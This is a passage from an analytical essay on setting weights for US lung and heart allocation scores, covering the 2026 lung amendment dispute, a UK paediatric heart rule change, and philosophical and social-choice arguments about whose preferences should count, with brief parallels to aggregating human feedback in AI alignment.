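| 15% weight, old scales | 4.5 | 7.1 | The sicker candidate |
| 15% weight, scale 2 | 11.3 | 7.1 | The nearer candidate |

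The steeper scale changes the order, which raising the weight alone would not have done. The phrase "from 10 to 15 per cent" describes only the change in weight. Before the vote, the vice chair had warned that new scales could push allocation back towards the old system of distance zones.

### HRSA's case for acting

HRSA's case was mainly legal. Its representatives told the committee that the change was meant to comply with the National Organ Transplant Act, which established the OPTN. Allocation had to be orderly and rational, not arbitrary. In the previous year, about one in five organs of all types had been allocated out of sequence, and HRSA estimated that this had affected roughly 90 per cent of patients on the waiting list. The OPTN also faced growing legal costs, which diverted money from work that could benefit patients.

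Patients are supposed to be able to see from a published score how the system will rank them. If procurement organisations ignore the ranking for 15 per cent of lungs, the weights describe only part of how lungs are allocated. The simulations also missed these departures, because they assumed that everyone followed the list. HRSA's representatives called the projected effect on deaths small and somewhat speculative for this reason. They also said that continuous distribution was designed to be easy to adjust, so the OPTN could correct any harm quickly.

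Sinha partly revised an earlier comment against the change and offered a medical argument for it. More patients seem to be in hospital by the time they receive a transplant. If very urgent patients can get lungs from across the country, programmes have less reason to list patients early, while they are still fairly well. More weight on proximity could weaken the incentive to wait and, over time, add years of life measured from the start of the disease. Sinha accepted that deaths on the waiting list might rise at first. This is a plausible hypothesis about how hospitals respond to weights, but the simulations did not test it.

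### The committee's case for waiting

By the time the board voted, HRSA's data showed that out-of-sequence allocation had already fallen for all organs, especially lungs, and was approaching its level before the score was introduced. Nobody had changed the weights, so something else must have caused the fall. Committee members suspected that closer attention had made procurement organisations more careful. Some board members replied that the improvement might not last once the attention faded.

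The committee preferred to deal with non-compliance directly. It wanted the OPTN to investigate the few organisations responsible for most of the cases, and several members wanted procurement organisations to make offers in batches. The board had already approved other measures, including better filters so that hospitals would not receive offers they would never accept. Some of these measures still needed approval from the federal Office of Management and Budget.

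The main objection to the new weights was that hard-to-match patients need lungs from a wide area. Short candidates, most of whom are women, already receive fewer transplants. The simulations suggested that transplants would fall slightly further for the shortest candidates and for children. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients warned that these disadvantages multiply when someone is both short and blood type O, and that the change might even increase out-of-sequence allocation if programmes tried to make up for their patients' reduced access.

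Patients with antibodies against other people's tissue may face a similar problem. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a compatibility-testing laboratory, noted in a comment to HRSA that the published modelling did not cover them. A patient group for Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a disease that can destroy the lungs, explained that its members are especially at risk. The disease also causes severe bleeding, which doctors treat with platelet transfusions, and these can produce the antibodies.

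One committee member asked whether being skipped raises a patient's risk of dying or leaving the list, and how any added risk compares with the risk from the new weights. The dispute depended on that comparison, but no one at the meeting had the data to make it. HRSA could count the patients whom procurement organisations had skipped, and the committee could point to simulated deaths, but these are different kinds of harm and neither side could convert one into the other.

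### After the change took effect

The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, almost six months after the emergency vote. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* lists the aims as shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance. Public comment ran from 20 May to 3 July, according to OPTN (2026).

Patient groups had begun to object before then. In February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to HRSA and the OPTN with the support of 17 other organisations, arguing that out-of-sequence allocation had "largely resolved itself". It later published a template letter that supporters could personalise and submit in about a minute. The foundation reported that, shortly before the deadline, nearly 350 people had used it. Many of the comments therefore share the same wording. They show that organised patients opposed the change, but not what a representative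 group of patients would have thought.

The professional comments were more specific. Fourteen directors of lung programmes in California and Washington cited Valapour and colleagues' May 2026 analysis in the journal *Chest*. Even before the change, West Coast programmes had about 30 per cent fewer donors available than Midwestern ones, after adjustment. The new rules reduced availability in every region and more than doubled the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed programmes. The fall in every region presumably means that each programme's patients can compete for fewer donors, which matters most for patients who are hard to match. It doesn't mean that surgeons will transplant fewer lungs overall.

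Procurement organisations also had doubts, although the change was meant to simplify their work. Infinite Legacy supported the effort to reduce out-of-sequence allocation but told HRSA that efficiency should not come at the expense of urgency. LifeLink of Florida accepted the board's authority to overrule its committee but wanted the board to explain why it had done so. Darren Lahrman, the executive director who signed LifeLink's comment, also sits on the board.

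The amendment expires in May 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the board adopts or replaces it. The OPTN (2026) agenda for July, the first after comments closed, did not include a vote on it, and neither did the August agenda.

The new weights will be hard to evaluate for the same reason as the old ones. Out-of-sequence allocation was already falling before May 2026, so a low rate afterwards would not show that the change had worked. HRSA expected useful compliance data within about two months, but harm will take longer to detect. The registry's representative pointed out that deaths on the lung list are rare enough that a real increase might not be statistically clear until much later. Patients who wait longer may also survive to transplant in much worse condition, which the death count would not show. In June a board member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation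 by organ to help evaluate the change. HRSA was still building that feature, according to OPTN (2026).

### Children's hearts in the UK

By contrast, a British decision in December 2026 gave more priority to a disadvantaged group, children needing heart transplants, after public pressure. Under the old UK rules, hearts from donors aged 16 or over went to adults ahead of children. Few children become donors, and older children and teenagers can often use an adult's heart. Urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

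Children's heart specialists and families campaigned against the rule, and members of parliament raised it in debates in late November. On 2 December NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, announced that from the following week urgent child patients would come ahead of adults for suitable adult hearts. It expects heart transplants for children to rise by a third.

The British campaigners could point to a large gap in actual waiting times, while opponents of the US change had to rely mostly on simulations. The British campaign also concerned a single rule about who comes first, whereas the US groups wanted to restore a set of weights in which many considerations counted a little. Unless more hearts become available, each extra transplant for a child under the new rule will mean one fewer for an adult.

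## Arguments over who may set the weights

The lung dispute was partly about authority, since the OPTN's board overruled its own committee. Surveys and simulations cannot show who should prevail, because that depends on what makes a decision fair. Arguments about fairness can still be judged by whether their premises hold for organ allocation and whether their conclusions follow.

### Whose judgement counts

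Every group of stakeholders has some claim to a say in setting the weights. Patients' survival depends on the policy, and professionals see how it affects people. Donors and their families provide the organs. Other citizens help pay for transplants through public insurance, and any of them could need an organ or donate one.

Patients have the most at stake, but not everyone affected can answer a survey. People waiting today know their diagnosis, blood type and nearest hospital, so their interests may differ from those of people who will fall ill in five years. Other patients never get onto the waiting list. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that a committee at each hospital decides whom to list, partly on subjective criteria, and that regulators cannot see whom it turns away.

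Professionals know the most about the facts. A surgeon can judge how a long flight affects a heart, but can't determine from that knowledge how many years of life are worth one death on the waiting list. Arguably, facts and values are hard to separate, since someone who has watched patients die waiting understands better what a death on the list means. That is a good reason to have professionals describe the outcomes to other respondents, but a weaker reason to give them extra votes.

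Even if everyone agreed on which groups to include, volunteers might not represent them. Suppose 30 per cent of patients want a high weight on some attribute and are three times as likely as other patients to answer a survey. They will then make up 56 per cent of the patients who respond. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers in the same way would not change that figure. Counting each group equally, as the OPTN did for hearts, would not change it either, because the distortion is within the patient group.

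Volunteers' comments are more useful than their averaged answers, because one person can raise a point that everyone else has missed. For example, patients with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome explained why the new lung weights could harm them.

Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they train language models on people's conflicting judgements. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should borrow from the theory of voting. If they can't ask everyone affected, they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. Small children and others who can't state their preferences would need someone to speak for them.

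They also propose a way to correct an unrepresentative sample. Developers would train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate each option. They would then simulate the ratings of a population with the right mix of characteristics and merge those ratings using a rule they had chosen openly. The usual method instead fits one model to all the answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats respondents as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise.

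An organ committee could try the same correction, using respondents' roles, ages and regions. It would work only if respondents had much the same views as people with the same characteristics who didn't answer. In the example of the patients above, the two groups' views differ, so the simulated population would reproduce the error. A random sample avoids this problem if most of the people invited agree to take part.

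Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether everyone's answers should count equally. Some respondents know more than others, and some have influenced one another, so their answers are not independent. But weighting answers by knowledge requires somebody to decide who knows more, and the people who know most about organ allocation often work for hospitals that the result will affect.

### Answers that serve the respondent

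Anagnostides and colleagues argue that such interests can distort the weights. Patients and their families benefit from exaggerating the importance of any factor that would move them up the list. Hospitals have an interest in how the score measures survival. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients rates them twice a year, partly on how many transplanted organs still work after one year, and a hospital with a poor rating can lose its insurance contracts. A hospital that does better on one-year than on five-year survival therefore has a reason to recommend that the score use one-year survival.

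Hospitals respond to incentives when priority is at stake. New rules in 2018 gave higher priority to heart candidates on a balloon pump, a device that supports a failing heart. The share of patients on a pump before their transplant then rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent. However, a doctor's choice of device directly changes a patient's rank, whereas one person's survey answer has very little effect.

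One person's exaggeration would have had little effect on the published heart weights. If a hospital professional had raised her weight on proximity by 40 percentage points, the final weight would have risen by 0.02 points, because her group had 396 members and a fifth of the influence. The same exaggeration by one of the 12 laboratory staff would have raised it by 0.7 points.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that people vote more on principle when their own vote is unlikely to matter, because they then have little to gain from voting selfishly. If so, answers to a large survey should be more sincere than votes in a small committee. However, people with a shared interest can exaggerate together. All five groups of heart respondents gave similar weights, which is some evidence that no group did so on a large scale. Comparing the groups would not reveal whether respondents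 from urban and rural hospitals exaggerated in opposite directions within the same group.

Discounting answers from people with a stake in the outcome would also discard some of what they know. An urban surgeon who puts a high weight on proximity may be protecting her hospital, or she may have seen donor hearts fail after long journeys. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge a similar argument, that doctors who choose a device to raise a patient's priority may be correcting for a rule that understates how ill the patient is.

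The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that planners can't rely on a general voting rule to remove every incentive to misreport. They can still reduce the risk of misreporting without guessing at motives, for example by choosing respondents at random and publishing results separately for each type of hospital.

### Values that perhaps should not count

A sincere answer may still express a value that a public body should not act on. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that planners should leave out some of people's preferences when adding them up. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) explains the argument with Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might support the rule because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference. He might also support it because he despises black people, which is an external preference,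 one about what other people should get.

Dworkin would count only personal preferences. Suppose two patients need the same heart and want it equally, and ten other people want it to go to the patient they like more. If planners count all 12 preferences, that patient gets the heart. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the better-liked patient benefits from other people's preferences as well as his own.

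The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out those ten preferences is "undercounting", since it ignores something that ten people care about. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting is circular, because the ten preferences are surplus only if they shouldn't have counted in the first place.

Dworkin also argued that counting a Nazi's wish that Jews should get less conflicts with the principle that made adding up preferences attractive, which is that everyone's preferences count equally. Chang doubts that counting the wish is strictly contradictory, but thinks it is awkward for planners, because they would sacrifice some people's interests to satisfy a theory they themselves consider false. Giving such preferences a small weight would not be enough, because a large enough majority could still outweigh the people it despises.

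Dworkin's rule would discard almost everything the organ surveys collected, because a nurse's view about how to share hearts between children and adults, for example, is an external preference. It would mainly leave answers from patients who want an allocation rule that favours themselves, which are among the answers that Anagnostides and colleagues worry about.

This conflict arises because Dworkin was discussing how to add up people's welfare, and other people's opinions of a patient are not part of that patient's welfare. People answering an allocation survey are judging what would be fair, so they need to draw on their opinions about others without being distracted by their private interests.

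A narrower filter makes more sense for judgements of fairness. Chang cites the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker's suggestion that planners exclude external preferences only when they deny people's equal worth. Even this filter is hard to apply, because different motives produce the same choices. A respondent who ranks heavy drinkers last may expect them to damage the new kidney, hold them responsible for their illness, or look down on them. Planners would therefore have to exclude the attribute altogether or ask people for their reasons.

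Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, defends filtering preferences as something to try before turning to rights. A right can block a cruel outcome, but by then officials have already insulted the people concerned by treating contempt for them as a legitimate reason. *Laundering preferences* offers several justifications for filtering that rely on people's own values. For instance, some people wish they were less prejudiced, so ignoring their prejudice respects what they want. Another justification, taken from Harsanyi, is that planners satisfy preferences out of sympathy, which gives them no reason to help anyone be cruel.

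The most serious objection is that whoever applies the filter can choose the result. Conitzer and colleagues similarly worry that developers who correct people's answers for psychological biases could use the "corrections" to remove inconvenient opinions. Goodin answers that officials should override preferences only when people will later be glad they did, and that voters can punish officials who misuse this power. This safeguard is weak for organ allocation, because patients who lose priority may die before the next election and few voters follow the details of a composite score.

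A better reply is that officials influence the result even if they filter nothing, because they choose the attributes, the groups and the options. Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard method of training language models on comparisons behaves much like Borda voting, and that near-duplicate options can change its results. Suppose 60 people prefer policy A to policy B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins by 60 Borda points to 40. An official then adds policy C, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below it. B now wins with 140 points to A's 120 and C's 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

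Excluding some answers openly is less dangerous than making a hidden choice of this kind. Officials could announce what they will exclude before they see any answers, and publish the results with and without the exclusions.

### Limits on what an average can decide

Planners can also restrict the policy itself, whatever values went into the objective. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, Dworkin distinguishes goal-based from rights-based arguments against censorship. The goal-based argument is that censorship would make society worse off in the long run, while the rights-based argument is that it wrongs the people it restricts, even if society as a whole would be better off.

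A weight lets a policy trade one goal against another. At the average exchange rates from Zilberstein and colleagues' survey, a policy could lower the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by almost 15 percentage points if it gained one life year per heart. With enough extra life years, the rate could fall to almost zero. A constraint would set a minimum rate that the policy had to meet regardless of how many life years it gained.

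There are too few donor hearts for anyone to have a right to one. Patients could have a right to some minimum chance of getting a heart, or a right that officials not use certain facts against them. A policy can provide one of these protections without the other, as the cases of race and sex show.

Dale and colleagues describe a formula for rating donated kidneys that raised the estimated risk of failure by about 20 per cent if the donor was black. This made those kidneys look worse, and hospitals discarded more of them. When researchers removed race, the formula predicted failures almost as well. Given two kidneys, it correctly identified which would fail first 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 64.0 per cent with race included. The OPTN dropped race from the formula in 2024.

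A similar ban on using sex would have harmed women who needed a liver. The liver score relies partly on creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Women have less muscle on average, so the score understated how ill they were. To correct for this, the version introduced in 2023 gives women 1.33 extra points, and early studies suggested it would prevent at least 20 deaths a year on the waiting list.

US law already constrains the choice of weights. The federal Final Rule, in force since March 2000, forbids policies that depend on where a candidate lives, except to the extent that its other requirements make this necessary. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old lung candidate in New York, sued over a policy that offered lungs first to patients in the donor's local area. Within days, and without first asking the public how much distance should count, the OPTN replaced the local areas with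 a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital.

Congress has also told the OPTN to address the particular health needs of children, and civil rights laws forbid discrimination by race or disability. These laws rule out some policies but don't determine which of the rest to adopt. In the lung dispute, HRSA cited the transplant act to support giving proximity more weight, while the committee's concern for hard-to-match patients fits the Final Rule's aim of promoting access.

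Critics also object to constraints. Every minimum guarantee takes organs from other patients, and if enough groups receive one, no policy can satisfy them all. Somebody must then decide which guarantee to relax, which is another trade-off. Still, people who would never agree on a full set of weights may agree that no group's chances should fall below some level. Analysts can also calculate how much each guarantee harms other patients, so that a committee can reconsider any that harms them too much.

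### When a region does better on its own

A shared system could guarantee that nobody loses by joining. In *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, Okada (2026) studies regions that merge their waiting lists. In the model, patients and organs arrive at random, and an organ goes to waste if no compatible patient is waiting. Merging the lists saves some of these organs because a patient in another region may be able to use them. Okada proves that some shared policy therefore always leaves every region better off.

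A utilitarian policy, which maximises the total benefit to patients, may not be one of them. In Okada's example, "high-benefit" patients gain twice as much from a transplant as "low-benefit" patients. One time period is the average time a patient survives without a transplant. In each period, Region 1 has on average one donor organ, one new high-benefit patient and one new low-benefit patient. Region 2 has 0.2 organs, five new high-benefit patients and one new low-benefit patient.

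The table shows the share of patients who receive an organ and each region's average benefit per patient. The figures for the utilitarian policy are calculated from Okada's formulas, with ties between regions broken in Region 1's favour.

| | Separate lists | Shared list, utilitarian | Shared list with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, high-benefit patients | 40% | 45% | 45% |
| Region 1, low-benefit patients | 26% | 2% | 17% |
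| Region 2, high-benefit patients | 4% | 14% | 11% |
| Region 2, low-benefit patients | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Average benefit, Region 1 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Average benefit, Region 2 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Under the utilitarian policy, Region 2's many high-benefit patients go ahead of Region 1's low-benefit patients, who almost never receive an organ. Region 1's average benefit is about 14 per cent lower than it would be with a separate list. The guarantee in the last column restores it to that level. One way to do this is to hold a lottery when patients join the list that moves about 46 per cent of Region 1's low-benefit patients ahead of Region 2's high-benefit patients. The total benefit is about 6 per cent lower than under the utilitarian policy, but still far higher than with separate lists.

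Okada also applied the model to the 11 US transplant regions, using kidney data from 2023. A single national list produced 2.58 per cent more transplants than separate regional lists, but four regions did worse. With a guarantee for each region, the gain was the same and no region did worse. The guarantee did not reduce the gain only because this version of the model assumed that every patient benefits equally, so the total benefit depended only on the number of transplants. Okada presents the model as a benchmark, not an evaluation of the current US system.

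A region may not deserve such a guarantee. Region 1's advantage comes from having many donors and few patients, and its low-benefit patients did nothing to earn priority over people elsewhere who would benefit more from a transplant. The guarantee also makes priority depend on where a patient lives, which the Final Rule restricts. It protects only a region's average, and Region 1's low-benefit patients still do worse than they would with separate lists. Okada shows that the guarantee can instead cover each type of patient in each region, but this lowers the total benefit by a further 4.4 per cent.

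The best argument for the guarantee is practical. Eurotransplant allocates organs across several countries, and a country that kept losing organs might leave. US hospitals must belong to the OPTN to perform transplants, so they cannot realistically leave, but people can stop registering as donors. Anagnostides and colleagues report that declining trust in the allocation system has already led to a significant drop in registered donors. A policy that maximises the benefit from a fixed supply of organs could do less good overall if it reduces the supply.

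Separate systems are also one way to deal with disagreements about values. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree strongly could each have an AI system that suits them, although they warn that this may divide people unnecessarily. Regions could likewise choose their own weights for allocating organs. In Okada's model, however, fully separate regions would waste organs that patients elsewhere could have used.

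### Why should the losers accept the result?

When a patient dies who would have lived under different weights, defenders of averaging argue that reasonable people disagree about these trade-offs and that the merged objective gave everyone's values the same influence. Averaging also gives minorities influence in proportion to their numbers, whereas a majority vote may give them none.

But influence on the weights does not guarantee any effect on the policy. A small change in the weights may leave the ranking of policies the same, so a minority can lose every time. The answer also assumes that the respondents represent the people bound by the result. If they don't, equal influence among respondents gives a patient outside the sample little reason to accept the result.

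The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a different answer in the late 1990s, for insurers and health services that refuse to fund some treatments. They called it accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions:

- Decision makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
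- People can challenge a decision, and decision makers can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Someone makes sure that the first three conditions hold.

An average alone does poorly on the second condition. If a candidate asked why urgency should make up 37.4 per cent of a heart score, the only explanation would be that 702 people's answers produced that figure. The 20 per cent weight for children in the original lung score is easier to defend because the committee chose it to reach a target transplant rate. The 2026 lung amendment meets the conditions only in part, since HRSA published its aims but the public had no chance to challenge the amendment before it took effect.

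Critics object that these conditions do not determine an answer. Fair-minded people could accept the reasons for a weight of 20 per cent and also the reasons for 30. Officials must also judge which reasons are relevant, and this gives them much the same power as a filter on preferences. Daniels and Sabin could reply that their conditions are for cases where people can't agree on a principle to settle the matter. A committee could use the conditions to reject badly justified options, then average the remaining ones or vote on them.

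Deliberation lets ordinary people take part in the reasoning. A citizens' jury typically brings together one or two dozen members of the public for several days to question expert witnesses and discuss a problem. In 2002 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on what treatments to provide, set up a Citizens Council of 30 people, a cross-section of the population. NICE asked it about values, such as whether a patient's age should count, and left clinical questions to experts. The council thought that age should matter when it affects how much a patient will benefit or how risky a treatment is, but that NICE shouldn't value one age group's health above another's.

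Some evidence suggests that discussion changes people's views. The economists Paul Dolan and Richard Cookson and their colleague Brian Ferguson tested this in 1999 with 60 patients from two general practices in northern England, who met twice in small groups. At first about half wanted smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs to have lower priority for health care, but many no longer did after the discussions. Respondents in the US kidney exchange study, who ranked heavy drinkers lower, had no such discussion.

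*Laundering preferences* cites observations of village meetings in Thailand. Villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and they cared more about the community's needs as the discussion went on. Goodin believes people filter their own preferences in public because they can't easily defend a selfish or spiteful demand in front of others. This self-filtering avoids the main objection to official filters, since nobody else decides which values to remove.

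A change of mind is not always an improvement. Participants may defer to a confident speaker, or hide a view without giving it up. In an experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people discuss political issues with others of similar leanings, and most groups became more extreme. Organisers can reduce this risk by mixing people with different views and giving them balanced evidence. Even then, discussion may not produce weights. The German focus groups discussed urgency and benefit at length but could not agree on how to balance them.

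A jury also may not speak for the public it was drawn from, because its members think differently after several days of evidence. Supporters reply that a jury is meant to show what ordinary people would think if they had time to study the problem. But people who have not been through that process may see no reason to accept the jury's conclusion. A committee could help by publishing the arguments that changed jurors' minds, so that others can judge them.

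Most deliberative bodies only give advice, so officials can overrule them. In 2006 most members of the Citizens Council wanted NICE to make some allowance, in exceptional cases, for the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger even at very high cost. NICE decided not to, explaining that the resources would come from other patients, who are anonymous and may have nobody to argue for them. Council members therefore knew why NICE had overruled them, even if they disagreed with the reason. LifeLink asked for the same kind of explanation when the OPTN's board overruled its lung committee.
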